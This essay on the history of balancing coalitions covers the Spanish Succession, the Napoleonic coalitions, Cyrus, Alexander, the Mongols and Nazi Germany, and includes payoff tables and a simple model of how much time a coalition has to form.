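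Joint command was easier while William III ruled both England and the Dutch Republic. After he died in 1702, the Duke of Marlborough led the English and Dutch field armies, but Dutch deputies travelled with him and could forbid him to use their troops in battle. In 1704 he told them he was going to the Moselle but marched on to the Danube, where he and the imperial commander, Eugene of Savoy, destroyed a French and Bavarian army at Blenheim. The victory saved Vienna and kept Austria in the war.

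The allies cooperated less well farther south. *Britain, Austria, and the "Burden of War" in the Western Mediterranean, 1703–1708* argues that bad personal relations can damage an alliance more than disagreement about strategy. It finds that the threat of failure often forced the important compromises, as after the allied defeat at Almansa in Spain in 1707.

### Why the alliance broke up

The terms on which Portugal joined the alliance had changed the purpose of the war. The sea powers needed Portuguese harbours, and to get them they committed themselves to putting Leopold's younger son, Archduke Charles, on the Spanish throne. Thompson judges that the alliance had largely achieved its original aims by 1708. In 1709 Louis was eager for peace, but the allies demanded that he help drive his grandson out of Spain, and he refused.

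In April 1711 Charles's elder brother, Emperor Joseph I, died without a son. Charles now stood to rule Austria as well as Spain, and an Austrian king in Madrid began to look as dangerous to Europe as a French one. Britain signed an outline agreement with France that October and stopped its subsidies in 1712. The Dutch took over paying many of the German troops, but the remaining allies lost at Denain that July. Britain and the Dutch made peace at Utrecht in 1713, and Charles fought on until 1714.

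British ministers had opened secret talks with France before Joseph died, so his death cannot fully explain why Britain made peace. The Tories had won the election of 1710 by promising to end an expensive war, and the allies' defeats in Spain that winter made it unlikely that they could ever put Charles on the Spanish throne. After Joseph's death, the government could cite the danger of an Austro-Spanish union as a respectable reason for a peace it already wanted.

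Britain may also have had less to fear from Charles than from Philip. In 1698 William's envoy, the Earl of Portland, told French ministers that a Spain under Austrian rule would be no threat at sea for a long time, since neither Spain nor Austria had a navy. A Spain linked to France would have the support of the French navy.

At Utrecht and in the treaties that followed, Philip kept Spain and its American empire and gave up his claim to the French throne. Austria gained the Spanish Netherlands, Milan, Naples and Sardinia, and Savoy gained Sicily. The Dutch got the right to garrison barrier fortresses. Britain took Gibraltar, Minorca, Newfoundland, Nova Scotia and the *asiento*, a contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America. An older general history, *War of the Spanish Succession*, notes that these terms matched the allies' aims of 1701 unusually closely, and that Louis's family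 lost more of the Spanish empire than William had thought necessary. If so, the years of fighting after 1709 gained the allies little.

### Balance as a reason and as an excuse

The allies described the war as a defence of the balance of power, a fairly new phrase in politics. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, finds that it became common enough for public controversies only in the mid-seventeenth century, first in England. The 1713 peace treaty between Britain and Spain used the phrase. A 1718 treaty, reproduced on the website Heraldica, calls the permanent separation of France and Spain the only method found for "fixing a durable balance in Europe".

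Public appeals to the balance of power are weak evidence of motive, because any government could make them. Even French ministers warned Portland in 1698 that Austria would upset the balance if it inherited Spain. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argues that the great powers after Utrecht talked about balance while seeking primacy. For example, Austria and Spain considered annexing parts of France in 1725, and Austria's chancellor wanted to destroy Prussia in 1756. Sofka attributes the failure of such plans more to a shortage of money than to restraint.

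The private negotiations of 1698 are better evidence of England's motives. The French ambassador in London reported that everyone expected English trade to be ruined if Louis controlled Cadiz and the Spanish colonies. William at first asked for ports to protect that trade, including Havana. Then he and Louis agreed to give Spain and its colonies to Joseph Ferdinand, a young Bavarian prince, while France and Austria took shares of Spanish Italy. William no longer needed the ports, because neither the French nor the Austrian dynasty would control Spain. Protecting trade was a large part of England's aim, but the danger to trade came mainly from the prospect of French control, so the commercial motive is hard to separate from the wish to limit French power.

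Religion both helped and hindered the coalitions. Louis's treatment of Protestants pushed Brandenburg towards the Dutch, and his support for the Catholic James II threatened the English political settlement. But the Catholic Leopold consulted his theologians before allying with William, a Protestant who had just overthrown James.

Kaufman and colleagues' definition of balancing excludes a ruler who joined a coalition only to win a title, but includes a government that paid for his regiments in order to check France. A few governments with strong reasons to fear Louis could use such titles and payments to assemble a large coalition of rulers who were much less concerned about him.

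### Whether Louis wanted hegemony

According to recent research that Thompson cites, Louis seized fortresses such as Strasbourg and Luxembourg largely to defend France's borders. In 1713 Louis claimed, in a document printed with the *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713*, that he had fought only for his grandson's rights. The claim was self-serving, but he had twice agreed to divide the Spanish inheritance. The first plan failed because Joseph Ferdinand died in 1699. The second would have given Archduke Charles Spain, its colonies and the Spanish Netherlands, but Leopold rejected it because he wanted Spanish Italy. If Louis had then refused the Spanish king's will, the whole inheritance would have gone to Charles.

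Louis's conduct after accepting the will was harder to defend. He preserved Philip's right to inherit the French throne, moved troops into the barrier fortresses and sent French advisers to Madrid. Other governments had to judge him by what France could do with Spain's resources, and his past wars gave them little reason to trust his assurances. Storrs points out that England still waited more than a year before declaring war, and rejects the view that the war was inevitable.

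Spain did not remain a French satellite for long under its Bourbon king, Philip V. In 1719, four years after Louis's death, France invaded Spain as an ally of Britain. The regent of France, the Duke of Orléans, had a personal reason to enforce the Treaty of Utrecht, because Philip's renunciation of the French throne had made Orléans next in line to the nine-year-old Louis XV.

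## Why five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed and the sixth won

Napoleon repeatedly forced other great powers out of a war in a single campaign, which Louis XIV never did, although he fought most of Europe. Between 1805 and 1809 Napoleon defeated Austria twice, Russia twice and Prussia once. By 1810 he ruled or directed most of the continent west of Russia, and Europe has rarely come closer to the Chinese outcome.

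Six coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1814, and only the last one won:

| Coalition | Main members | Decisive event | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 1792–October 1797 | Austria and Prussia, then also Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic and Sardinia | Napoleon's Italian campaign, 1796–97 | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | French victories at Marengo and Hohenlinden, 1800 | Russia quarrelled with its allies and left; Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
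| Third, April–December 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden | French victories at Ulm and Austerlitz | Austria made peace and the Russian army went home |
| Fourth, October 1806–July 1807 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | French victories at Jena and Friedland | Russia and Prussia made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, April–October 1809 | Austria and Britain, with Spanish and Portuguese forces | French victory at Wagram | Austria made peace |
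| Sixth, February 1813–May 1814 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Sweden, Spain and Portugal, and Austria from August 1813 | Allied victory at Leipzig | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |

When Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, the four main allies renewed their alliance within weeks, and British, Dutch, Prussian and other German troops defeated him at Waterloo in June.

During the first five coalitions, at least one of Austria, Prussia and Russia was always at peace with France. All three fought France at the same time only in 1813. Having many other members did not make up for the absence of one of these powers. By March 1793 the First Coalition included virtually every European state except Russia, and it still broke up (Schneid 2011, *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*).

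The members of that coalition had other priorities. Russia was taking more of Poland, and Prussia turned east to secure a share. Jarrett (2017) adds that the British prime minister, William Pitt, had few like-minded allies and could put few troops on the continent. His hostility to France also conflicted with his wish to limit Russian expansion, and Parliament had little enthusiasm for funding either aim.

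### How France kept winning

In 1789 the French army had no more than 156,000 men. By Schneid's figures, Austria could field 497,000 men at full wartime strength, and Prussia 195,000. In August 1793 the revolutionary government decreed the *levée en masse*, a mass conscription that began with unmarried men aged 18 to 25, and by the end of the year France had 750,000 soldiers. Schneid thinks historians have exaggerated the decree's importance, because the worst danger had passed by the 1794 campaign and the government could not supply such a large army. The army shrank to 400,000 by 1795. A 1798 law that made conscription permanent probably mattered more to Napoleon, since it gave him new recruits every year.

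The revolution also changed who commanded these men, because many noble officers emigrated and able soldiers rose quickly to replace them. Napoleon was an obscure artillery captain in the summer of 1793 and a general by the end of the year, aged 24. Hui counts conscription, promotion by merit and the new tax system as self-strengthening reforms like those Qin had carried out, and thinks they finally allowed a European state to profit from conquest.

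Defeated countries paid for much of the next war and supplied soldiers for it. In 1808 Napoleon made Prussia promise 140 million francs and limit its army to 42,000 men. According to Hui, Napoleon's allies provided about half of the 600,000 troops he mobilised against Russia in 1812. King Zheng of Qin is said to have raised the same number against Chu from Qin alone, although France may have had more people than all the Warring States together. Napoleon needed defeated armies for his next campaign, so he could not treat them as Qin did, and they were free to turn on him if he began to lose.

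France also made separate deals with its strongest opponents. The peace of 1795 let Prussia keep northern Germany neutral, and Prussia stayed out of the next two coalitions. In 1797 Austria gave up Belgium and Lombardy but received most of the Venetian Republic. After Austerlitz, Napoleon gave Prussia Hanover, which belonged to the British king, so Britain and Prussia were soon at war. At Tilsit he encouraged Tsar Alexander I to attack Sweden, from which Russia took Finland. Each gift hurt another potential coalition member. But Napoleon was careless about keeping these bargains. In 1806 he offered to return Hanover to Britain, and when the Prussians found out, they mobilised against him.

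### The case that Europe did not balance

In *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996), Rosecrance and Lo argue that Napoleon threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did after 1945, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union throughout and against Napoleon only in 1813–15. In their view, the number of great powers cannot explain the difference. Neither system was bipolar in power, they hold, but both were bipolar in threat, because one state was plainly the danger.

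The political scientist Daniel Whiteneck replied in detail to Rosecrance and Lo in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001). In his summary of their case, France's opponents had more warships, soldiers and industry, and the military technology of the time favoured the defender. Balancing ought to be easiest under these conditions. Rosecrance and Lo attribute its absence to Napoleon's mixture of threats and rewards. Each French victory made the next threat more believable, so a government that received an acceptable offer preferred to stay out.

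The dates of the wars give this argument a good deal of support. Between the start of 1798 and the end of 1812, Austria was at war with France for less than three years and Prussia for nine months. For the whole period from 1792 to 1815, Whiteneck counts 13 years of war against France for Austria and 8 for Prussia, but counting each war from its outbreak to the peace treaty gives only about 9 years for Austria and 5 for Prussia. Britain fought France for more than 20 years in the same period.

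For their history, Rosecrance and Lo rely heavily on Paul Schroeder's *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994). Schroeder found that states facing a threat often hid from it, by declaring neutrality or withdrawing into their own affairs, or joined the stronger side. Prussia hid from 1795 to 1806. Bavaria joined France, signing an alliance in August 1805, before the fighting started, and its ruler became a king the following January. Schroeder also described a third response, "transcending", in which states try to contain the conflict by agreeing on rules or institutions.

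On this account, even coalition members often pursued goals other than checking France. Austria and Prussia went to war in 1792 partly to gain land, and they were competing over Poland in the same years. Kaufman and colleagues do not count a war fought only for territory as balancing.

### British leadership and repeated defeats

Whiteneck replies that most of these states had no real choice. They signed treaties with France after losing battles, which is submission rather than bandwagoning. Austria made peace in 1801 with French troops within 40 miles of Vienna, and Russia came to terms in 1807 only after France wrecked its army at Friedland. By his count, five of the seven states fought before making terms.

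This is convincing for Austria and for Russia in 1807, but much less so for Prussia. Prussia left the First Coalition in April 1795, when Poland mattered at least as much to its government as France did, whereas Whiteneck dates its exit to 1793 and attributes it to losses on the Rhine. Prussia also stayed neutral in 1809, although he says it declared war alongside Austria. He writes that Spain had to choose between joining France and destruction, while Schneid says that the Spanish minister Manuel de Godoy saw the French alliance of 1796 as a chance to regain power overseas at Britain's expense. The two accounts are compatible, since a French army had recently occupied Catalonia, but Godoy was at least partly bandwagoning for gain.

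The more original part of the reply concerns Britain. Whiteneck argues that a continental state's decision depended on whether Britain was actively leading the resistance, and sets this out as two games. The numbers rank the outcomes for Austria from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Austria's choice and France's policy | Without British leadership | With British leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Austria stays out, France rewards it | 3 | 3 |
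| Austria stays out, France threatens it | 2 | 1 |
| Austria joins a coalition, France offers rewards | 4 | 2 |
| Austria joins a coalition, France threatens it | 1 | 4 |

France does better by threatening in both games, whatever Austria does. Without British leadership, a threatened Austria stays out of the coalition, because staying out gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1. With British money, ships and troops, Austria joins, because joining gives it 4 rather than 1.

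However, the result depends on the rankings, which are open to question. They place joining a British-led coalition against a threatening France as Austria's best outcome, yet Austria had done this four times by 1809 and lost every time. A realistic payoff should include the chance of winning, which depended on Prussia and Russia as well as Britain. British help could also come too late. In 1809 about 40,000 British troops landed on the Dutch island of Walcheren more than three weeks after Austria had lost at Wagram, and fever then killed thousands of them.

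Hui argues that Britain's determination to check France, even for selfish reasons, made balancing much stronger in Europe than it had been in China. Britain was at peace with France for only fourteen months between February 1793 and April 1814. It could keep fighting because of its fleet and the system of public credit it had developed during the wars against Louis XIV. Any government that decided to resist Napoleon could therefore find an ally already at war with him and willing to subsidize its efforts. No rival of Qin fought on like this after the others had made peace.

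Rosecrance and Lo are right that resistance on the continent was intermittent and badly coordinated, and their account of Prussia is largely right. But Austria began new wars in 1805 and 1809, each time after losing the previous one. In 1799 France declared war first, though Schneid says Austria had spent the short peace seeking British subsidies and a Russian alliance and preparing its armies. This record is hard to describe as a refusal to balance. In all three wars, at least one of Austria's natural partners stayed out. France's opponents therefore failed early on partly because they did not form a full coalition and partly because France defeated the incomplete ones they did form.

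### What changed by 1813

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812, and within six months most of his soldiers had died, deserted or been captured. Austria had supplied about 30,000 of the soldiers and Prussia about 20,000 under treaties signed that spring. In December the Prussian commander, Yorck, declared his troops neutral without his king's permission. Prussia formally allied with Russia in February 1813.

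The disaster in Russia did not defeat Napoleon by itself. He raised a new army and beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May, at Lützen and Bautzen, although he had lost so many horses in Russia that he lacked the cavalry to pursue them. By August he again had roughly 400,000 men in Germany, but the allies clearly outnumbered him once Austria declared war that month. After the retreat from Russia, it still took a coalition of four great powers more than a year to remove him, although the political scientist John Vasquez writes that overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated him.

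Reform made the Prussian and Austrian armies harder to beat, but it could not make up for missing allies. After Jena, Prussia abolished serfdom, opened the officer corps to commoners and trained recruits in rotation, which got round the 42,000-man limit on its army. In 1813 it added conscription and a militia, and by August it had about 270,000 men under arms from a population of around five million. Austria had reformed its army earlier. It defeated Napoleon at Aspern-Essling in May 1809 but lost at Wagram six weeks later, with no other great power fighting beside it in central Europe.

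British subsidies also increased. Whiteneck puts them at £9.5 million for 1793–1802 and £23.25 million for 1803–12. The historian John Sherwig put the total for all the wars at nearly £66 million. If these figures are comparable, about half the money came in the last three years. Britain had also paid members of the coalitions that failed, so money alone cannot explain the victory. The subsidies let states that had already decided to fight keep larger armies in the field.

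The allies' strategy was new. At Trachenberg in Silesia in July 1813, the Russian and Prussian rulers agreed on a plan with Crown Prince Bernadotte of Sweden, a former marshal of Napoleon's, and Austria adopted its main ideas. Their forces would operate as three armies, and any army that Napoleon attacked in person would retreat while the others advanced against his subordinates and supply lines. Between late August and early September, the allies beat four of those subordinates in separate battles. They suffered their one serious defeat at Dresden, where the main army stayed to fight Napoleon himself. In October the three armies converged on him at Leipzig with more than 300,000 men against about 200,000.

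Coalitions usually fought with separate armies under separate commanders, which had often allowed Napoleon to defeat the armies one at a time. The plan turned this separation into an advantage, but it worked only because each ally trusted the others to keep advancing while it retreated.

That trust nearly collapsed in February 1814, when Napoleon won several battles in quick succession and the Austrians considered making peace. In March the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, got the four powers to sign the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised to pay the other three equal shares of £5 million that year. The alliance was to last twenty years. Earlier treaties had contained similar promises, but this one covered all four great powers and committed them to defend the settlement after the war.

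Schneid says the allies finally understood that cooperation was worth more than their individual interests. Schroeder similarly thought that European statesmen had learned from repeated failure, which resembles Wilkinson's suggestion that rulers in the ancient Near East were learning to balance. But this learning did not stop Britain and Austria from signing a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia in January 1815, while Napoleon was in exile, because Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony. A few weeks later, Napoleon's return gave the allies a common enemy again.

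### Whether a more cautious Napoleon could have kept his empire

*The Wars of Napoleon* describes the debate over whether the wars came from Napoleon's ambition, the other powers' determination to overthrow him, ideology or the economic rivalry between Britain and France. It rejects the idea that he was a man of peace whose enemies left him no choice. He wrote little about strategy beyond a few bland maxims, as *The Strategies of the Napoleonic Wars* (2025) notes, so historians mostly infer his aims from the occasions when he could have stopped.

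In 1802 Britain accepted French predominance in western Europe in exchange for peace. Napoleon then imposed a settlement on Switzerland, annexed Piedmont and occupied Parma, all within the year. Britain also broke the treaty by refusing to leave Malta. A more patient ruler might have kept the peace longer and used it to rebuild the French navy.

After Tilsit in 1807, Napoleon's only great-power enemy was Britain, which he could not invade. He tried to ruin its trade by closing the continent's ports, a policy known as the Continental System. This required control of every coast, which was a main reason he invaded Portugal in 1807. He took over Spain in 1808 and annexed Holland and the north German coast in 1810. Spain alone tied down roughly 200,000 or more French troops for years. At the end of 1810, Tsar Alexander opened Russian ports to neutral ships and taxed French luxuries, and Napoleon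 began preparing to force him to comply.

Napoleon's overexpansion and Britain's balancing are difficult to treat as rival explanations, since he attacked neutrals and allies largely because Britain would not make peace. Hui argues that anyone seeking universal domination has to attack neutrals and followers at some point, so what matters is how and when they do it. Qin took weakened neighbours one at a time, whereas Napoleon invaded Russia, the largest country in Europe, while he was still losing men in Spain.

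If Napoleon had tolerated Russia's trade with Britain, his hegemony would probably have outlasted 1814. No coalition was forming against him on the continent in early 1812. Austria was bankrupt, Napoleon was married to its emperor's daughter, and Prussia was too frightened to refuse him troops. Whiteneck claims that Britain was bound to win so long as it could attract allies and use its wealth and navy, but in 1811 there were hardly any allies available. The empire would have been much less likely to survive Napoleon's death, because his heir was an infant and most of his subjects had no reason to want it to continue.

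In the summer of 1813 Napoleon had another chance to limit his losses. The Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, proposed a peace under which Napoleon would give up his Polish satellite, the Duchy of Warsaw, along with the Adriatic provinces he had taken from Austria and the north German ports. Prussia would recover much of its territory. Napoleon would have kept Belgium, the Rhineland, Holland and most of Italy. He let the talks fail. By Metternich's account, he said that hereditary kings could lose twenty battles and return to their capitals, but a self-made ruler could not.

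The offer may not have been entirely sincere. Austria had already promised to join the war if Napoleon refused, and Metternich could use a refusal to show that Napoleon was the obstacle to peace. Russia and Prussia wanted harsher terms. Even so, if Napoleon had accepted, Austria would have found it difficult to fight, and without Austria the allies had lost both of that spring's major battles.

In November 1813, after Leipzig, the allies suggested that France keep the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees as its borders. Napoleon first gave an evasive answer, and by the time his government accepted in December, the allies had withdrawn the suggestion. In February 1814 they offered only the borders of 1792, which he rejected. The November terms might have brought Napoleon peace with Austria but not with Britain, because they would have left Antwerp in French hands, which Castlereagh was determined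 to prevent.

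## How the speed of conquest compares with the speed of coalition

After Austria first made peace with France in 1797, the other great powers took sixteen years to assemble a coalition that could beat Napoleon. Croesus, the king of Lydia, planned to assemble one against Cyrus of Persia in five months, but Cyrus conquered Lydia before he could.

Herodotus, in *Histories* 1.73–1.80, says that Croesus already had alliances with Egypt, Babylon and Sparta when he fought Cyrus at Pteria, in central Anatolia, in about 547 BCE. Neither side won. Croesus thought his army was too small, so he returned to Sardis, his capital, asked his allies to meet him there in the fifth month, and dismissed his mercenaries for the winter. Because the battle had been so even, he did not expect Cyrus to follow him. But Cyrus learned that the Lydian army was about to disperse and marched so quickly that he arrived before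 any news of his approach. Croesus sent out his cavalry, but Cyrus had put riders on his baggage camels, and their smell drove the Lydian horses back.

Croesus retreated behind his walls and sent new messengers to ask for immediate help. In the next chapters of Herodotus, reprinted by the website Classical Wisdom, the Spartans had their ships ready to sail when they heard that Sardis had fallen after a fourteen-day siege. Some of this is probably folklore, since Herodotus also gives Croesus a reign of exactly fourteen years. But if the outline is right, buck-passing was not the reason the coalition failed, because the Spartans wanted to come and Herodotus mentions no refusal from Egypt or Babylon.

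### The stages of coalition and conquest

Members of a coalition have to recognise the threat, agree on terms, mobilise their forces and bring them together. Croesus had recognised the threat and agreed terms with his allies before he crossed into Persian territory, but he lost because the coalition did not mobilise and combine its forces in time.

Recognizing the threat can take much longer than the other steps in forming a coalition. Qin began its reforms in 356 BCE, but Hui thinks it became the unmistakable threat only in 284. Governments have reasons to wait, since the danger may pass or another state may deal with it. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* treats the value of waiting as one of the main influences on how states respond to a possible threat.

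Agreeing on terms can take years even when both sides want an alliance. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, but the Franco-Russian alliance did not take full effect until 1894, partly because of a political scandal in France. Mobilised allies may still fail to join forces in time, as in 1805, when Napoleon captured an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians reached it.

A conqueror has to win the campaign and then absorb the territory. Cyrus won his campaign in Lydia within weeks, but absorbing the country took longer. He left a Lydian named Pactyes in charge of Croesus's gold, and as soon as Cyrus had gone, Pactyes used it to hire soldiers and besiege the Persian commander in Sardis. Cyrus had to send an army back. Until it is absorbed, a new territory may tie down more troops than it supplies.

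The challenger can often see a coalition coming and may attack before it is ready. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, model two states trying to form an alliance against a third, which can go to war to prevent the alliance until it takes effect. Each attempt to form it succeeds with probability r, so the alliance takes 1/r rounds on average, or four rounds if r is 25%.

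This suggests that new alliances should often provoke wars, but Benson and Smith found little evidence of such wars between 1817 and 2007. One of their explanations is that a target has the most reason to attack just before a powerful alliance takes effect, when it has the least time to do so. Another is that allies can offer the target concessions in return for its consent, or deliberately limit the alliance. In 1990, for example, the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for large loans, a limit on NATO troops and a timetable for withdrawing its own troops.

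Both explanations are less reassuring when the target is a conqueror. A concession that satisfies an ordinary rival may help a would-be hegemon win its next war. The model also assumes that every state knows the others' interests and strength, so it leaves out the time governments spend deciding whether a threat exists.

### How much time a coalition has

Let s be the challenger's share of all the power in the system, and let e be the fraction of their own strength that the other states manage to pool against it. The others can match the challenger as long as e(1 − s) is at least s, which means that s must not exceed

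e / (1 + e)

If they pool everything, the limit is 50%. If they pool 60%, it is 37.5%.

Suppose the challenger starts with 25% of the total. If its share grows by 10% a year (to 27.5% after the first year), it reaches 37.5% in about 4 years. At 2% a year, it takes about 20 years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure e or s precisely for any historical system.

Each year of delay also raises the share of their strength that the other states must pool to match the challenger. At the start, a third is enough. After six years, they need about 80% if the challenger grows at 10% a year, but only 40% if it grows at 2%. At 10% growth, the challenger holds over half of all power after a little more than seven years, and no coalition can match it. This is the second threshold in Fiammenghi's account.

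A single conquest can also strengthen a challenger so much that a coalition that could have defeated it a few months earlier is now too weak. For example, if a challenger with 30% of the total power overruns a rival with 15% and can use half of what it captures, it then has about 41% of the power that remains.

The model's biggest simplification is to assume that only strength matters, when better generals can defeat a stronger coalition and water or mountains can protect a weaker one.

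### Alexander and the Persian Empire

Persia had dominated the Near East for two centuries when a Macedonian advance force crossed into Anatolia in 336 BCE. Alexander followed with his main army in 334. Darius III, the Persian king, had far more subjects and money than Alexander, but he needed time to gather troops from provinces stretching from Egypt to Central Asia.

Alexander therefore fought Persia's forces one army at a time. At the river Granicus in 334 he faced only the governors of Anatolia and their Greek mercenaries. Darius brought a royal army to Issus in 333 and lost. He then took nearly two years to assemble another, while Alexander captured the Phoenician ports and Egypt. Darius lost again at Gaugamela in October 331, and one of his governors had him killed the next year.

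Persia's possible allies in Greece also acted too late to save Darius. Agis III of Sparta was meeting Persian commanders on the island of Siphnos to ask for ships and money when the news of Issus arrived. They gave him ten ships and thirty talents of silver. Agis and several neighbouring states rose against Macedonia in 331, but Athens stayed out and Alexander's regent defeated them in a final battle that historians date to either that autumn or the next spring.

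It is hard to know how much difference more time would have made. Alexander won every major battle he fought, including two against the king's own army, so a larger Persian force at the Granicus might have lost as well. The surviving narratives date from centuries later, rely heavily on writers who admired him, and contain little reliable information about Persian planning.

### The Mongol conquests

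Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206 and attacked Xi Xia, a kingdom in what is now north-western China, in 1209. Its ruler asked for help from the Jin dynasty, which controlled northern China, but the Jin emperor refused. The Mongols invaded his territory two years later and took his capital, on the site of modern Beijing, in 1215. Xi Xia, now a Mongol vassal, spent much of the next decade fighting the Jin.

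The Song dynasty in southern China helped the Mongols destroy the Jin in 1234. Within about a year, the Song were at war with the Mongols. The Song had made much the same mistake a century earlier, when they helped the Jin destroy the Liao dynasty and then lost northern China to the Jin.

The Mongols did not complete their conquest of the Song until 1279, so Chinese governments had decades to combine against them. Lack of time cannot explain why they didn't. Old hatreds and the hope of recovering lost land are better explanations, as they are for Qin's rivals.

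Farther west, speed mattered more. The shah of Khwarazm, who ruled much of Central Asia and Iran, spread his army among his cities, and the Mongols took the most important ones between 1219 and 1221. In April 1241, Duke Henry of Silesia fought a Mongol army at Legnica in Poland while King Wenceslaus of Bohemia was reportedly a day's march away with reinforcements. Henry lost the battle and died, and two days later another Mongol army defeated the Hungarians.

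Many of these victims had no practical way to form a single coalition. The kings of Hungary and the emperors of the Song did not take each other into account, so by the usual definition they were not in the same state system. The Mongol conquests are therefore better evidence about each region separately than about resistance across Eurasia.

Historians still dispute why the Mongols withdrew from central Europe in 1242. Proposed explanations include the death of the Great Khan, a shortage of pasture and the strength of European castles. In 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt defeated a Mongol force at Ain Jalut in Palestine, after most of the Mongol army in the region had gone back east. Soon afterwards the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on the western steppe, sided with the Mamluks against the Mongol rulers of Iran and became one of the most useful opponents of further Mongol expansion.

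### Germany from 1939 to 1945

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. John Mearsheimer's theory of great-power politics, as summarised in The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, predicts this pattern. Threatened states pass the buck, and the would-be hegemon defeats some of them separately until the survivors see that only a great coalition can stop it.

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) argues that the European powers acted differently before the two world wars because they expected different kinds of war. They committed themselves firmly to their allies before 1914, but before 1939 they left the work of resisting Germany to one another. In 1914 most leaders thought a major offensive could decide a war in weeks, so an ally had to help immediately or not at all. Russia invaded East Prussia in August before it had finished mobilising, because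 its planners feared that France would fall first. Russia lost an army of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg, but the invasion led Germany to move two army corps away from the western front.

Leaders in the 1930s remembered the trenches of the First World War and expected conquest to be slow. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold off Germany for a long time, and one of his generals had returned from the Spanish Civil War convinced that massed tank offensives would not work. When France collapsed, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Even Hitler had expected only a limited victory from the main armoured attack.

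If Christensen and Snyder are right, governments form alliances in advance when they expect conquest to be quick, but think they can wait when they expect it to be slow. A fast conqueror is therefore most dangerous when other governments expect it to be slow, because they are less likely to have formed a coalition before it attacks.

Stalin's delay has other explanations. He had recently killed or imprisoned many of his senior officers and wanted time to rebuild the army. His 1939 pact with Hitler also gave him eastern Poland and a free hand in the Baltic states, which looks more like bandwagoning for gain than buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder do answer the common objection that Poland lay between the Soviet Union and Germany, since the two countries shared a border from September 1939 and Stalin still waited.

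Estimates of arms production by the economist Raymond Goldsmith show how exposed Britain was. In billions of 1944 dollars:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Germany's share of the four | 37.5% | 23.5% | 17% |

In 1940 Germany's arms production equaled 60% of the other three powers' combined total. Britain, the only one of the three at war, produced 35% of that total. By 1942 all three were fighting, and American arms production had grown thirteenfold. Arms production is a crude measure of strength, and the United States used much of its output against Japan, but the change is large enough to show how a late coalition could recover. The other powers' production grew faster than Germany's, a possibility that is easy to miss when looking only at the challenger's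 growth.

Hitler's own decisions did much to create the coalition against him. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on an alliance after months of talks in 1939. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and within three weeks Britain and the Soviet Union promised not to make a separate peace. In December Hitler declared war on the United States.

The coalition against Germany had time to form because German forces could not quickly reach all of its members. The Channel protected Britain, and the Atlantic protected the United States. The Soviet Union lost an enormous area in 1941 but moved more than 1,500 factories east. Croesus, by contrast, had only one capital, and Cyrus could reach it before winter was over.

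### Eleven bids compared

The table gives rough dates for eleven bids for hegemony. Each bid starts with an event that gave other leading states clear reason for alarm. Dominance dates from the point when the challenger had conquered its main rivals or they could no longer match it. Defeat dates from the setback or settlement that ended the bid. An effective coalition is the first to unite the main states that eventually stopped the challenger.

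| Challenger | Threat visible | Dominance or defeat | Years | Effective coalition | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrus | 550 BCE, defeat of Media | Dominance: 539, capture of Babylon | 11 | None | – |
| Alexander | 336 BCE, advance force in Anatolia | Dominance: 330, death of Darius | 6 | None | – |
| Qin | 284 BCE, defeat of Qi | Dominance: 257, control of about half the territory | 27 | None that lasted | – |
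| Rome in the Greek east | 197 BCE, defeat of Philip V | Dominance: 188, settlement with Antiochus | 9 | None | – |
| Mongols in China | 1215, capture of the Jin capital | Dominance: 1279, conquest of the Song | 64 | None | – |
| Charles V | 1525, capture of Francis I | Defeat: 1552, flight from Innsbruck | 27 | 1552, German princes and France | 27 |
| Philip II | 1580, takeover of Portugal | Defeat: 1598, peace with France | 18 | 1596, France, England and the Dutch | 16 |
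| Louis XIV | 1672, invasion of the Dutch Republic | Defeat: 1713, Peace of Utrecht | 41 | 1689, England, the Dutch and Austria | 17 |
| Revolutionary and Napoleonic France | 1797, Austria makes peace | Defeat: 1814, Napoleon's abdication | 17 | 1813, all four other great powers | 16 |
| Germany | 1914, invasion of Belgium and France | Defeat: 1918, armistice | 4 | 1914, France, Russia and Britain | 0 (3 to include the United States) |
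| Germany | March 1939, occupation of Prague | Defeat: 1945, surrender | 6 | December 1941, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | Almost 3 |

Many of these dates are debatable. Dating Qin's bid from its reforms in 356 BCE would make it last 99 years instead of 27. Dating Hitler's from the remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 would double the time the coalition took. Assyria is missing because its power rose and fell too often for any single starting date to make sense.

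The four effective coalitions against Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV and France took between 16 and 27 years to form, whereas Cyrus, Alexander and Rome became dominant in 6 to 11 years. European coalitions would often have been too late against those conquerors. The last two columns cannot show that coalitions caused the challengers' defeats, because a coalition counts as effective only if its members eventually stopped the challenger.

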